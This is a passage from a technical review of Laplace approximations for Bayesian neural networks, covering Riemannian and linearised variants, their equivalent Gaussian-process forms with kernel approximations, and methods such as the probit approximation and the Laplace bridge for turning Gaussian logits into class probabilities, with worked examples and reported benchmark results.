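Paths tend to bend away from regions where the loss rises steeply, so the draws are more likely to be networks that fit the data. On each of six small classification data sets, the method gave a lower NLL than the trained network, the sampled prediction and the linearised prediction. On the 5,000 MNIST images, its NLL was 0.115, against 0.167 for the trained network and 0.204 for the linearised prediction. Its ECE of 0.025 was better than the linearised prediction's but worse than the trained network's. The method also depended much less on tuning the prior precision.

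Part of the improvement may come from draws that stay too close to the trained weights. Yu, Hartmann and colleagues (2023), in *Riemannian Laplace Approximation with the Fisher Metric*, showed that the method gives too narrow a posterior even when the true posterior is exactly Gaussian. Each path has a fixed length measured along the surface, so any climbing leaves less length for moving away from the trained weights. For a single weight whose true posterior has standard deviation 1, a draw that should land at 1 lands at 0.89, and one that should land at 2 lands at 1.53. More data do not remove the error. Yu and colleagues propose measuring length with the Fisher matrix plus the curvature of the prior instead. Their version becomes exact with unlimited data, and is also exact whenever the true posterior is a smooth transformation of a Gaussian.

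The main obstacle is computation, because every draw requires solving a differential equation, and each step of the solver needs gradients and curvature products over the training data. The number of steps grows with the number of weights. Bergamin and colleagues reduced the computation by using a random fifth of the data for each path, but used only small networks. *Reducing Memorisation in Generative Models via Riemannian Bayesian Inference* (2026) has since applied a Riemannian Laplace approximation to generative models.

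### Refitting on the model's own prediction

The self-supervised Laplace approximation of Rodemann and colleagues avoids sampling weights altogether. To find the probability of a candidate value y at a new input x, add the pair (x, y) to the training data and refit. If the model can accommodate the new pair without much change, y was a plausible value. Applying Laplace's method to the evidence with and without the new pair gives

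log p(y | x, D) ≈ change in log likelihood + change in log prior − ½ (change in log det of the curvature).

This is exactly the linearised prediction for a linear model with Gaussian noise, but it can differ for a network because refitting moves the weights, which changes the curvature.

Refitting for every test point is expensive, so Rodemann and colleagues also propose a faster version that leaves the weights where they are. Its weakness is easiest to see with one output and noise of fixed variance σ². Under the GGN, adding a point at x multiplies the determinant of the curvature by 1 + JΣJᵀ/σ². The faster version then gives the network's own prediction a density of

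1 / √(2π(σ² + JΣJᵀ)),

which is the same as under the linearised prediction. But the curvature that a point adds does not depend on y, so away from the peak the density falls off as quickly as the noise alone would make it. Uncertainty about the weights lowers the peak without widening the curve. Refitting would supply the missing width, since the refitted model moves part of the way towards y.

In their 2026 experiments, the faster version tended to give intervals that were too narrow. On simulated data, its 95% intervals contained only 76% of the test values, while those of the standard Laplace approximation contained all of them. On seven of eight real regression data sets, both self-supervised versions had a lower NLL than standard Laplace, partly because standard Laplace's intervals were much too wide. The exception was a set of blood tests for liver disorders, where both versions narrowed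 the intervals too much. The faster version's 95% intervals covered 49% of the values and the refitted version's 74%, compared with 91% for standard Laplace.

### Where a first-order expansion misleads

Linearisation prevents bad weight draws from distorting predictions by ignoring the network's nonlinear dependence on its weights. When the draws are good, that nonlinearity can reflect real uncertainty, which linearisation leaves out. In the tanh example, the derivative of the output with respect to w is 0.71 at x = 2 but only 0.03 at x = 4, because the unit has saturated, so w contributes almost nothing to the error bar far from the origin. This does no harm in the example, because the data rule out negative slopes. If they did not, the output at x = 4 could plausibly be close to +5 or −5, and the linearised error bar would not reflect this.

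In the extreme case the slope is exactly zero. With a strong prior of α = 10, the best weights in the two-weight chain are θ₁ = θ₂ = 0. The Jacobian is zero for every input, so the linearised prediction has no epistemic uncertainty. Sampling the weights and running the original network, however, gives outputs with a standard deviation of 0.1 at x = 1.

ReLU networks have the additional problem that their error bars can jump. When an input crosses the point at which a hidden unit switches on, the output changes continuously, but its derivative with respect to the unit's bias jumps from zero to the value of the outgoing weight, which makes the error bars jump too. Foong and colleagues saw such jumps on their sine-wave data and used only tanh units for their Laplace results. With many units, each jump is usually small compared with the size of the error bars.

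The linearised prediction at one input can also be sensible when the individual functions it averages over are not. With the draw w = −0.5, the linearised tanh model gives 0 at x = 0, −0.64 at x = 0.5 and 3.76 at x = 2. The original network cannot produce a curve that falls and then rises, because it is monotonic in x for every w and b. Applications that need whole functions, or the joint distribution of outputs at several inputs, therefore depend more on the accuracy of the expansion than applications that need one error bar at a time.

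## The equivalent Gaussian process and its approximations

In the linearised Laplace approximation, the network's output is a linear function of Gaussian weights, so its values at any set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. A distribution over functions with this property is a *Gaussian process*. The process is defined by its mean function, which gives the expected output at each input, and its *kernel* κ(x, x′), which gives the covariance between the outputs at x and x′. Observing the output at one input narrows down the output at another if the kernel between them is large, but does not help if it is zero.

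The weight-space formula inverts a matrix with one row per weight, while the Gaussian process formula inverts a matrix with one row per training output. Both matrices are usually too large to invert, but the Gaussian process formula allows approximations that reduce the number of data points instead of the number of weights.

### The kernel of a trained network

Give the weights a Gaussian prior with mean zero and covariance matrix S. Averaging the linearised network f(x, θ*) + J(x)(θ − θ*) over this prior gives a Gaussian process with

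mean f(x, θ*) − J(x)θ* and kernel κ(x, x′) = J(x) S J(x′)ᵀ.

For the usual prior, with the same precision α for every weight, the kernel is J(x)J(x′)ᵀ/α. If the network has a single output, J(x) is the vector of that output's derivatives with respect to the weights. The kernel is then the dot product of two such vectors, divided by α, so two inputs count as similar if changing the weights tends to move their outputs in the same direction.

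The product J(x)J(x′)ᵀ is the *neural tangent kernel*, which Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler introduced in 2018 to study how gradient descent trains very wide networks. As the width goes to infinity, this kernel approaches a fixed function that stays the same throughout training. The Laplace approximation evaluates the kernel for a network of ordinary width at the trained weights θ*, so the kernel reflects what the network has learned. The "prior" over functions therefore depends on the training data through θ*.

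### Two formulas for one variance

Take a network with one output and stack the Jacobians of the N training inputs into a matrix A with N rows. Let Λ be the diagonal matrix of the loss's second derivatives with respect to the outputs, which are all 1/σ² for squared error with noise variance σ². The weight-space covariance is Σ = (AᵀΛA + αI)⁻¹. The standard formula for the posterior variance of a Gaussian process is

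κ(x, x) − κ_xN (K + Λ⁻¹)⁻¹ κ_Nx,

where K = AAᵀ/α holds the kernel values between training inputs, and κ_xN holds those between x and the training inputs. The first term is the variance under the prior, and the second is the reduction due to the data.

This is exactly the variance J(x)ΣJ(x)ᵀ of the previous section. To see why, multiply out both sides of

(AᵀΛA + αI) Aᵀ = AᵀΛ (AAᵀ + αΛ⁻¹).

Moving the two bracketed matrices to opposite sides gives ΣAᵀΛ = Aᵀ(AAᵀ + αΛ⁻¹)⁻¹. Now multiply on the right by A. The left side becomes ΣAᵀΛA, which equals I − αΣ, and so

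Σ = (1/α) (I − Aᵀ(AAᵀ + αΛ⁻¹)⁻¹A).

Multiplying by J(x) on the left and its transpose on the right gives the Gaussian process formula. The formula agrees with the two-weight linear model of the first section. That model's kernel is the dot product of the inputs, so the prior variance is 2 at both (1, 1) and (1, −1). Twelve training examples at (1, 1) reduce the variance there by 1.92, leaving 0.08, or a standard deviation of 0.28. The kernel between (1, 1) and (1, −1) is zero, so the standard deviation at (1, −1) stays at 1.41.

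For softmax classifiers, Λ has no inverse, because adding the same constant to all scores leaves the probabilities unchanged. Writing the middle matrix as Λ^½(I + Λ^½KΛ^½)⁻¹Λ^½ avoids inverting Λ.

With C outputs, the kernel matrix has NC rows. For CIFAR-10, with 50,000 training images and ten classes, it takes up one terabyte at 32-bit precision, compared with 400 terabytes for the Hessian of a network with ten million weights. For ImageNet, with about 1.28 million images and 1,000 classes, it would take up more than six million terabytes. Filling the matrix also takes a lot of computation, because every entry is a dot product between two Jacobian rows, each with one element per weight.

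### One training point, then two

A network with two ReLU hidden units shows how the variance shrinks near data. The first unit has input weight 1 and the second −1, both biases are 0, and both output weights are 1, so the network computes |x|. Only the first unit is active for positive inputs, and only the second for negative ones. The network has six weights, counting the hidden units' biases. With α = 1, the kernel is 2xx′ + 1 if x and x′ have the same sign, and 0 if their signs differ.

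Suppose the noise variance is 0.1. A training point at x = 1 has a prior variance of 3, so the variance at any positive input falls to

2x² + 1 − (2x + 1)²/3.1.

The table gives the variance before any data, after this point, and after a second training point at x = −1.

| Input | No data | Point at 1 | Points at 1 and −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 1.50 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
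| 1 | 3.00 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 19.00 | 3.19 | 3.19 |

The first point removes 97% of the variance at x = 1 and 83% at x = 3, but none at x = −1. The reduction depends on whether an input activates the same hidden units as the first point. Distance alone does not explain it, since 3 and −1 are equally far from 1. The calculation inverts a 1 × 1 matrix for one point and a 2 × 2 matrix for two, whereas the weight-space formula would invert a 6 × 6 matrix.

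### The link for regression

Khan, Abedi and colleagues (2019), in *Approximate Inference Turns Deep Networks into Gaussian Processes*, derived this connection. Earlier links between networks and Gaussian processes held only in the limit of infinite width and averaged over weights drawn from the prior. Khan and colleagues started instead from the Laplace posterior of an ordinary trained network and proceeded in three steps:

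1. Compute the Laplace approximation with the GGN as the curvature.
2. Construct a linear regression problem that has exactly this Gaussian as its posterior. Its features are the Jacobians, and its targets are ỹₙ = J(xₙ)θ* − Λₙ⁻¹rₙ, where rₙ is the slope of the loss with respect to the output.
3. Rewrite the linear regression as a Gaussian process with kernel J(x)J(x′)ᵀ/α.

The equality in step 2 requires the gradient of the loss to be zero at θ*.

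The Gaussian process predicts the artificial target ỹ, so its predictions must be converted back to the real target y. For squared error, ỹ differs from y only by a known shift, and undoing it gives the linearised prediction of the previous section. The conversion works less well for classifiers. With two classes, it gives the label a Gaussian distribution with variance λ + λ²J(x)ΣJ(x)ᵀ, where λ = p(1 − p). At p = 0.5 and an output variance J(x)ΣJ(x)ᵀ of 10, the label variance is 0.875, but the variance of a label that is either 0 or 1 cannot exceed 0.25. The two terms can still serve as rough indicators of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, which is how Khan and colleagues used them.

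Khan and colleagues' 2019 experiments were small. On a one-dimensional regression problem with a gap in the data, a network with 32 hidden units gave wider error bars in the gap than either samples from a diagonal Laplace posterior or a standard Gaussian process did. They also used the evidence of the equivalent Gaussian process to choose the weight decay, noise level and width of networks predicting red wine quality. The chosen values gave low test error, but they cautioned that this result needed confirmation on larger networks.

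### Keeping a subset of the data

*Improving predictions of Bayesian neural nets via local linearization* extended the Gaussian process form to other likelihoods, including those of classifiers. To make it affordable, Immer, Korzepa and Bauer kept only m of the N training points. The method has three steps:

1. Choose m training points and compute their Jacobians.
2. Build the m × m kernel matrix and invert it, in time proportional to m³ + m²k for a network with k weights.
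3. For each new input, compute its kernel values with the m points and apply the variance formula, in time proportional to mk + m².

They treated the classes as independent, which replaces one mC × mC matrix with C matrices of size m × m. They used m = 3,200 for their image classifiers, so each matrix takes up only 41 megabytes, but storing the Jacobians for a network with ten million weights would take 128 gigabytes per class.

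In 2020 experiments on CIFAR-10, this subset was about 6% of the training images and gave an ECE of 0.017, about a quarter of the trained network's ECE and a fifth of the ECE from the linearised prediction with K-FAC. It also had the lowest NLL of the three, at 0.555. But K-FAC was better at detecting out-of-distribution images than the subset, which had an AUC of 0.820. On FashionMNIST the subset again had the lowest ECE, at 0.007, but K-FAC had a slightly lower NLL and a clearly higher AUC (0.955 against 0.918). Even 50 points were enough to improve on the trained network, and performance kept improving as the subset grew.

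Immer and colleagues attributed the better calibration to correlations between layers, which the kernel keeps and K-FAC drops. This is plausible, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of these correlations, because the two methods also differ in how much data they use and how they treat the classes. For a given prior, leaving out training points can only raise the variance. Near an omitted image, the model is as uncertain as if that image were not in the training data, unless the subset contains a similar one. Tuning the prior precision can correct the average width of the error bars but not this unevenness across inputs.

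### The Nyström method

A less wasteful approach lets every training point contribute, but compresses the kernel. Deng, Zhou and Zhu (2022), in *Accelerated Linearized Laplace Approximation for Bayesian Deep Learning*, did this with the Nyström method, an established technique that estimates a kernel's main components from a random sample of points:

1. Draw m training images, pick a random class for each, and compute the gradient of that class's score with respect to the weights.
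2. Form the m × m matrix of dot products between these gradients and find its r largest eigenvalues and their eigenvectors.
3. Use each eigenvector to combine the m gradients into one direction in weight space, scaled to length 1. Call the directions v₁, …, vᵣ.
4. Describe any input x by the r products J(x)v₁, …, J(x)vᵣ, collected in a matrix φ(x).
5. Go through the training set once, adding up φ(xₙ)ᵀΛₙφ(xₙ). Add α to the diagonal and invert the resulting r × r matrix G.
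6. Predict with covariance φ(x)G⁻¹φ(x)ᵀ.

Deng and colleagues used m = 2,000 and r = 20. With these values, the matrix G is tiny, and the method stores 20 vectors the size of the network. Each product J(x)v takes one forward pass, so a prediction takes about 20 forward passes.

The directions v₁, …, vᵣ are perpendicular to each other, so the method amounts to a linearised Laplace approximation that lets the weights vary only along r directions. It removes all uncertainty along the others, including the prior's. For the network that computes |x|, with the training point at x = 1 and the single direction given by the gradient there, the method returns the correct variance of 0.10 at x = 1. At x = 3 it gives 0.53 instead of 3.19, and at x = −1, where the data give no information, it gives 0 instead of 3. The error bound that Deng and colleagues proved reflects this loss, since it shrinks as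 m grows but keeps a term equal to the prior variance 1/α.

The method nevertheless improved calibration on large networks in 2022. On ImageNet, it lowered the ECE of a 50-layer residual network from 0.037 to 0.018, and that of a vision transformer from 0.039 to 0.022. The transformer's NLL hardly changed, falling from 0.700 to 0.695. Standard implementations of the other linearised Laplace variants ran out of memory or took too long on these networks.

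Deng and colleagues also found that adding training data first lowered the test NLL and then raised it, because the variance kept shrinking. Last-layer Laplace behaved the same way, and tuning the prior precision reduced the effect without removing it. They suspect that the model is misspecified, in which case its uncertainty should not vanish as fast as the formula implies. The small number of directions may also contribute, since a large data set determines 20 directions almost completely. To limit the problem, they stop adding data to G when the validation NLL starts to rise. This works as a correction to the variance, but the result is no longer the posterior given all the data.

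### Inducing points with a fixed mean

Sparse Gaussian processes summarise a large data set by a small number of *inducing points*, artificial inputs whose positions are free to move. The usual versions also change the mean prediction, which would throw away the accuracy of the trained network. Ortega, Rodriguez Santana and Hernández-Lobato (2024), in *Variational Linearized Laplace Approximation for Bayesian Deep Learning*, keep the network's output as the mean and use the inducing points Z only for the variance:

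κ(x, x) − κ_xZ (B⁻¹ + K_Z)⁻¹ κ_Zx.

K_Z holds the kernel values between inducing points, and B is a matrix that summarises the information in the data. If every training point is an inducing point, the best B makes the formula exact. The procedure places the inducing points by clustering the training inputs, then adjusts B, the prior variance and the points' positions by gradient descent on small batches. The computation per step grows with the cube of the number of inducing points but does not depend on N.

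Sparse Gaussian processes normally maximise a lower bound on the log evidence, which rewards a good fit and penalises variance at the training points. Here the mean is fixed, so the fit cannot change, and the bound is highest when the prior variance is zero and the error bars vanish. Ortega and colleagues replaced the average log likelihood in this bound with the logarithm of the average likelihood, which rewards variance where the network's predictions are wrong. This objective can still make the variance too small, so they stop the optimisation early using a validation set.

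Because the formula starts from the full prior variance κ(x, x), an input unrelated to any inducing point keeps wide error bars. For the network that computes |x|, with one inducing point at x = 1, the formula gives the correct variance of 3 at x = −1, where the Nyström method gave 0. On a one-dimensional regression problem, Ortega and colleagues found that their method tended to overestimate the exact variance and the Nyström method tended to underestimate it.

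For image classifiers on familiar data, the choice between the two made little difference. The table shows results for a 56-layer residual network on CIFAR-10. Ortega and colleagues took the figures for the other methods from the 2022 experiments.

| Method | Accuracy | NLL | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained network | 94.4% | 0.252 | 0.037 |
| Last-layer Laplace | 94.4% | 0.213 | 0.022 |
| K-FAC, all layers | 89.8% | 1.174 | 0.579 |
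| Nyström, 20 directions | 94.4% | 0.187 | 0.007 |
| Variational, 100 inducing points | 94.4% | 0.183 | 0.009 |

The K-FAC result does not show that the kernel approximations are this much better. An ECE of 0.579 at 89.8% accuracy points to an average confidence of about 32%, so the Gaussian was far too wide. Deng and colleagues could not explain the failure. They tuned the prior precision automatically for K-FAC but set it from the original weight decay for their own method, so a poor choice of prior may be partly responsible.

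The two kernel methods differ more on images from a different dataset. With a network trained on FashionMNIST and tested on handwritten digits, the Nyström method had an AUC of 0.874, the same as the trained network. The variational method with 200 inducing points reached 0.933 and K-FAC 0.932. One would expect this gap if the Nyström method discards the directions in which unfamiliar inputs differ from the training data. On the reverse task, K-FAC had an AUC of 0.949 and the variational method 0.921.

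Ortega and colleagues also predicted taxi trip durations from three million records. The variational method lowered the NLL from 3.76 to 3.28 but worsened the continuous ranked probability score, another measure of the whole predicted distribution, from 3.75 to 3.99. The method's main practical limit is that moving the inducing points requires derivatives of the kernel. The simplest way to compute them requires storing full Jacobians, which Ortega and colleagues considered infeasible for ImageNet.

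### Correcting the width afterwards

Both methods use early stopping and validation sets because the formulas do not reliably get the overall width right. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025) accept this in *CLAPS* and correct the width at the end. Their regression network predicts both a mean and a noise variance for each input. In the Gaussian process formula, these variances replace the constant σ² in Λ⁻¹, so noisy training examples reduce the uncertainty less. The kernel uses only the last layer, which keeps the matrix small.

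The correction, *conformal prediction*, divides each absolute error on held-out data by the predicted standard deviation and finds the value q that about 90% of these ratios do not exceed. The interval for a new input is the prediction plus or minus q standard deviations. Doubling all the standard deviations halves q and leaves the intervals unchanged, so only the relative sizes of the standard deviations matter. If the held-out and new data come from the same source, the intervals contain at least 90% of new targets on average, though not necessarily at each input.

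On real regression data sets, interval coverage was close to 90%, and adding the Laplace term made the intervals modestly more efficient than using the predicted noise alone. Kim and colleagues show that the term shrinks as the data cover an input better, so it matters mainly where the data cover the inputs unevenly.

For regression, the Gaussian process form gives predictions without sampling weights. But Rodemann and colleagues observed in 2026 that no sampling-free method had become a standard replacement for sampling in Bayesian neural networks.

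### Priors stated on functions

The approximations so far take their kernel from a prior on the weights, which few people can interpret. Nobody knows in advance how large a weight in the third layer should be, but a scientist may well know that a quantity varies smoothly or repeats every year. Cinquin, Pförtner and colleagues (2024), in *FSP-Laplace*, let the user state such knowledge as a Gaussian process prior with mean function μ and a kernel of their choice. The method then works as follows:

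1. Choose a set of *context points*, inputs at which the prior should influence the network. Let C be the prior's covariance matrix at these points.
2. Train the network on the usual loss, with weight decay replaced by the penalty ½(f − μ)ᵀC⁻¹(f − μ), where f and μ hold the values of the two functions at the context points.
3. Linearise the trained network. The prior's penalty on the function becomes a quadratic penalty on the weights, which plays the part of αI in the usual formula.
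4. Apply the Laplace approximation, using numerical methods that avoid storing large matrices.

For example, if the prior gives the outputs at two context points variance 1 and correlation 0.9, and μ is zero, the penalty is 0.53 for outputs of 1 and 1, but 10 for outputs of 1 and −1. Weight decay cannot directly encode this preference for similar outputs.

Linearisation is also necessary here because, with a penalty on the function, the posterior over the original network's weights would have infinite total mass. ReLU weights can be rescaled without changing the function, and the penalty stays the same under these rescalings. After linearisation, the penalty is quadratic, and the method ignores the directions in which the penalty is flat.

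A distribution over functions has no density whose peak could serve as the MAP estimate. Cinquin and colleagues instead look for a function around which small neighbourhoods hold at least as much probability as those around any other function. They prove that their training objective yields such functions for a relaxed problem, in which the function may differ slightly from anything the network can compute. They conjecture that this also holds without the relaxation.

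In the 2024 experiments, the method improved results on tasks with useful prior knowledge and was competitive on standard regression and classification. However, it no longer works on a network downloaded from elsewhere, because the prior is applied during training. The penalty does not directly influence the network between widely spaced context points, so their placement matters. The error bars reflect only part of the chosen prior, because the linearised network can represent only functions built from its Jacobian, and the method assigns zero probability to all others.

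## From Gaussian outputs to class probabilities

In classification, the linearised network gives a Gaussian over the logits, the inputs to the sigmoid or softmax. The prediction is the average of the resulting probabilities over that Gaussian. This average has no closed form, so classification needs one more approximation. A poor approximation can make the predictions badly calibrated even when the posterior is good.

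### Moderated outputs for two classes

MacKay (1992), in *The Evidence Framework Applied to Classification Networks*, argued that a classifier should report this average instead of the probability at the most probable weights. He called this a "moderated" output because averaging pulls the probability towards one half. He found that moderated outputs improved performance.

A two-class network has a single score f, which the sigmoid 1/(1 + e⁻ᶠ) turns into a probability. Suppose the score has mean 3 and variance 9. The probability at the mean is 0.95. Scores above the mean can add at most 0.05 to this, but 16% of the Gaussian lies below zero, where the network favours the other class. The average must therefore be well below 0.95. MacKay's approximation, which Spiegelhalter and Lauritzen had also used in 1990, takes three steps:

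1. Replace the sigmoid with a similar curve that has an exact average. The cumulative distribution function of the standard normal, Φ, has the same S shape. Its slope at zero is 1/√(2π) and the sigmoid's is 1/4, so the slopes match if sigmoid(f) ≈ Φ(λf) with λ = √(π/8) ≈ 0.63.
2. Average the new curve. Φ(λf) is the probability that a standard normal variable z falls below λf. If f has mean m and variance s², then z − λf is Gaussian with mean −λm and variance 1 + λ²s². The probability that it is negative is Φ(λm/√(1 + λ²s²)).
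3. Use the match from step 1 in reverse to return to the sigmoid.

The result is the *probit approximation*:

average of sigmoid(f) ≈ sigmoid(m / √(1 + πs²/8)).

In the example, the divisor is √4.53 = 2.13, so the score falls from 3 to 1.41 and the probability from 0.953 to 0.804. Numerical integration gives 0.806, and stopping after step 2 would give 0.811. Step 3 is also an approximation, but Mucsányi, Da Costa and Hennig report in *Rethinking Approximate Gaussian Inference in Classification* that it generally improves the result, perhaps because the sigmoid has thicker tails than Φ.

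Moderation never changes which of two classes the network predicts, so it doesn't affect accuracy. The divisor is positive, which means the moderated score has the same sign as the mean. The exact average also leaves the predicted class unchanged, because the sigmoid is symmetric about the point where it equals one half.

However, moderation can change how inputs rank by confidence. The trained network gives a probability of 0.88 to an input with mean 2 and variance 0.5, and 0.95 to the input with mean 3 and variance 9. Moderation lowers these to 0.86 and 0.80, which reverses their order. This matters to anyone who acts only on predictions above a threshold such as 0.85. Whether moderation improves the NLL depends on how often the network is right. For inputs like the second, lowering the probability to 0.80 improves the average NLL if the favoured class is correct less than about 89% of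 the time.

### Sampling the scores

With more than two classes, the most direct method is to draw score vectors from the Gaussian, apply the softmax to each and average the results. The error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of draws. In the two-class example, the probability has a standard deviation of 0.28 across draws, so averaging 10 draws gives a standard error of 0.09 and averaging 1,000 gives 0.009. Daxberger and colleagues note that using 10 or 20 draws is standard practice in Bayesian neural networks, which leaves visible noise in individual predictions.

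Sampling keeps the correlations between class scores, but this requires factorising the C × C covariance matrix for C classes, which takes time proportional to C³. Mucsányi and colleagues measured sampling time with a diagonal covariance, which avoids the factorisation. For a 50-layer residual network with 1,000 classes, drawing 1,000 score vectors took about 6% to 8% of total inference time. Ten draws took about 5% to 12% for a smaller network with ten classes. This extra time is acceptable on a server but may be undesirable on a small device.

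The *delta method* expands the softmax to second order around the mean scores, which gives its average in closed form, without sampling. It works only for moderate variances. For a two-class score with mean 3, it gives a probability of 0.77 at variance 9 but an invalid value of −0.07 at variance 50.

### The extended probit approximation

Gibbs generalised the probit approximation to many classes in a 1998 thesis. The formula shrinks each score according to its own variance before applying the softmax:

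average probability of class i ≈ softmaxᵢ(m₁/√(1 + πs₁²/8), …, m_C/√(1 + πs_C²/8)).

The computation grows only in proportion to the number of classes and needs no covariances. Some papers call this formula the mean-field approximation.

The derivation starts from the softmax probability of class i, written in terms of sigmoids of the score differences fᵢ − fⱼ. Instead of averaging the whole expression, it replaces each sigmoid with its average, which it estimates by fixing every other class's score fⱼ at its mean and applying the probit approximation. Taken literally, this divides all the scores by class i's factor when computing the probability of class i. The usual formula instead divides each score by its own factor, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. The two versions agree only if all the variances are equal.

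A two-class softmax shows how much these shortcuts can matter. The probabilities depend only on the difference between the two scores, so the correct answer depends only on the mean and variance of that difference. The table gives the probability of the first class.

| Mean scores | Variances | Correlation | Exact average | Extended probit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 0 | 9 and 0 | none | 0.81 | 0.80 |
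| 0 and −3 | 9 and 0 | none | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| 3 and 0 | 4.5 and 4.5 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| 3 and 0 | 9 and 9 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.80 |

In the second row, subtracting 3 from both scores leaves the softmax unchanged but removes all the moderation, because dividing a mean of zero still gives zero. In the third, the formula moderates too little because it ignores the uncertainty in the other score. In the fourth, the scores always move together, so their difference is certain and no moderation is needed.

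The guarantee about accuracy also no longer holds. With mean scores of 3 and 2 and variances of 9 and 0, the extended probit approximation gives the second class the higher probability, although the exact average is higher for the first. With three or more classes, even the exact average can change which class is most probable. Suppose the first two scores are known to be 0.1 and 0, and the third has mean 0 and a very large variance. The third score is far above the others about half the time and far below them otherwise, so the third class has an average probability of about 0.5. The first class has the highest mean score but an average probability of only 0.26.

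The software library *laplax* (2025) offers a variant that uses the joint Gaussian of each pair of scores and then normalises the results. This accounts for covariances, and the computation grows with the square of the number of classes. For two classes, using the variance of the difference between the scores gives MacKay's original formula, which would correct the last three rows of the table.

### The Laplace bridge

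The approximations so far return one list of class probabilities. A *Dirichlet distribution* is a distribution over such lists, so it can also express how uncertain the probabilities are. It has one positive parameter aᵢ per class and a density proportional to

p₁^(a₁−1) × … × p_C^(a_C−1).

The mean probability of class i is aᵢ divided by the sum of the parameters, and a larger sum makes the distribution narrower.

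Laplace's method cannot approximate every Dirichlet distribution directly, because the density goes to infinity as pᵢ approaches zero if aᵢ is below 1. In 1998 MacKay pointed out that rewriting the distribution in terms of softmax scores solves this. The change of variables removes the "−1" from each exponent and leaves a single, roughly bell-shaped peak. *Kernel Topic Models* (2011) inverted the resulting map, so that one can start from a Gaussian and obtain a Dirichlet. Hobbhahn, Kristiadi and Hennig (2020), in *Fast Predictive Uncertainty for Classification with Bayesian Deep Networks*, applied this *Laplace bridge* to neural networks. With the mean scores shifted to add up to zero, the parameters are

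aᵢ = (1/sᵢ²) × (1 − 2/C + e^(mᵢ) (e^(−m₁) + … + e^(−m_C)) / C²).

The formula ignores covariances, and the computation it needs is proportional to the number of classes. Hobbhahn and colleagues found it around 400 times faster than drawing 1,000 samples. On the CIFAR-10 test set, it took 0.017 seconds instead of 6.6. These times are too short to include running the network, so the speedup in total prediction time is much smaller.

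A weakness of the formula is that when all classes have the same variance, the variance affects only the width of the Dirichlet and not the mean probabilities. The factor 1/sᵢ² cancels when we divide aᵢ by the sum. In the two-class example, the shifted scores are 1.5 and −1.5, each with variance 2.25. The Dirichlet parameters are 2.34 and 0.12, which give a mean probability of 0.95, the same as the trained network gave.

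The 2020 experiments show the same insensitivity. When Hobbhahn and colleagues switched from a diagonal to a K-FAC posterior on CIFAR-10, the average confidence fell from 94.8% to 85.7% with sampling but stayed at 96.6% with the bridge. The bridge still ranked inputs about as well as sampling. With K-FAC, the AUC for separating CIFAR-10 from photographs of house numbers was 0.934 with the bridge and 0.939 with sampling.

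Researchers disagree about how well calibrated the bridge is. According to *laplax*, it often gives the best-calibrated probabilities when the variances are large. But Mucsányi and colleagues measured an ECE of 0.593 with it on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.010 for sampling from the same kind of posterior. Their version multiplies the scores by √(√(C/2)/V) before applying the bridge, where V is the sum of the class variances. This restores the missing moderation in the two-class example, where it gives 0.80, but with more classes it can moderate far too much. For example, when ten classes each have variance 1 and one class scores 10 points above all the others, the exact average gives that class a probability of 0.999, the original bridge gives 0.996 and the rescaled bridge gives only 0.58. The rescaling may therefore explain much of the poor result.

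The bridge is more useful when an application needs the whole distribution. Merging several classes gives another Dirichlet distribution, in which the merged class's parameter is the sum of the original classes' parameters, so uncertainty about a group of classes can be computed without sampling. Hobbhahn and colleagues used such properties to account for uncertainty when ranking ImageNet classes, instead of always listing a fixed number of top classes. They also proved that a class probability becomes more uncertain as its score does, provided the class's mean probability is high enough, which means above roughly one third when the parameters are large. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) has since used the bridge, again without the covariances, to certify that small changes to an input cannot change a classifier's prediction.

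### Output functions with exact averages

The difficulty comes from the softmax, so another option is to replace it. Step 2 of MacKay's derivation is exact for a network whose output function is Φ itself. Mucsányi and colleagues therefore apply Φ to each score separately and divide by the total so that the results add up to 1. For each class,

average of Φ(fᵢ) = Φ(mᵢ/√(1 + sᵢ²)),

with no approximation. A score with mean 1 and variance 3, for example, gives Φ(0.5) = 0.69 instead of Φ(1) = 0.84.

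Dividing by the total reintroduces an approximation error, because the average of a ratio generally differs from the ratio of the averages. The error is zero if the total is the same for every draw. A similar version applies a sigmoid to each class's output and uses the probit approximation. Mucsányi and colleagues proved that, in this version, the part of the error due to the probit approximation does not grow with the number of classes. Both versions ignore correlations between classes.

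Applying the same idea to the softmax works badly. If a class score f is Gaussian with mean m and variance s², the exact average of e^f is e^(m + s²/2), so the method adds half the variance to each mean score. If all classes have the same variance, these additions cancel and the prediction is the same as the trained network's.

The new output function requires different training, so a finished softmax network must be trained further before the method can be used on it. On ImageNet, Mucsányi and colleagues started from a pretrained softmax network and trained it for 50 epochs with a separate yes-or-no loss for each class. The next table shows their results with a Laplace approximation on the last layer. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, computed on ImageNet with a small vision transformer, measures how far each formula's result is from the average of 10,000 draws for the same output function.

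| Output function | Averaging | ECE on CIFAR-10 | Divergence on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 1,000 draws | 0.010 | – |
| Softmax | Extended probit | 0.012 | 0.033 |
| Softmax | Laplace bridge, rescaled | 0.593 | 1.790 |
| Φ | 1,000 draws | 0.009 | – |
| Φ | Closed form | 0.007 | 0.006 |

The closed form for Φ is about six times closer to its target than the extended probit approximation. The effect on calibration is much smaller, and the extended probit approximation does well despite its theoretical faults. On ImageNet, the vision transformer's NLL fell from 0.820 with softmax to 0.796 with Φ, and its accuracy rose from 79.6% to 80.7%. Some of the gains may come from the new training loss. In a residual network with no uncertainty over the weights, switching from softmax to the sigmoid version lowered the NLL from 0.937 to 0.915, although Φ made almost no difference there.

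Converting Gaussian outputs into class probabilities is also an obstacle for Gaussian process classifiers. *Simplex-to-Euclidean Bijection for Conjugate and Calibrated Multiclass Gaussian Process Classification* (2026) maps class labels to points in Euclidean space, which turns classification into regression and gives an exact Gaussian posterior, but converting that posterior into class probabilities still requires sampling.

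### Confidence far from the data

The probit approximation also explains how weight uncertainty limits the overconfidence of ReLU networks. As an input moves away from the data, its score eventually grows in proportion to the distance, which drives the trained network's confidence towards 1. Kristiadi and colleagues showed that the derivatives of the score with respect to the weights grow at the same rate, and so does the standard deviation s of the score. Far from the data, the 1 under the square root becomes negligible and the moderated score approaches

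|m| / √(πs²/8) = 1.60 × |m|/s,

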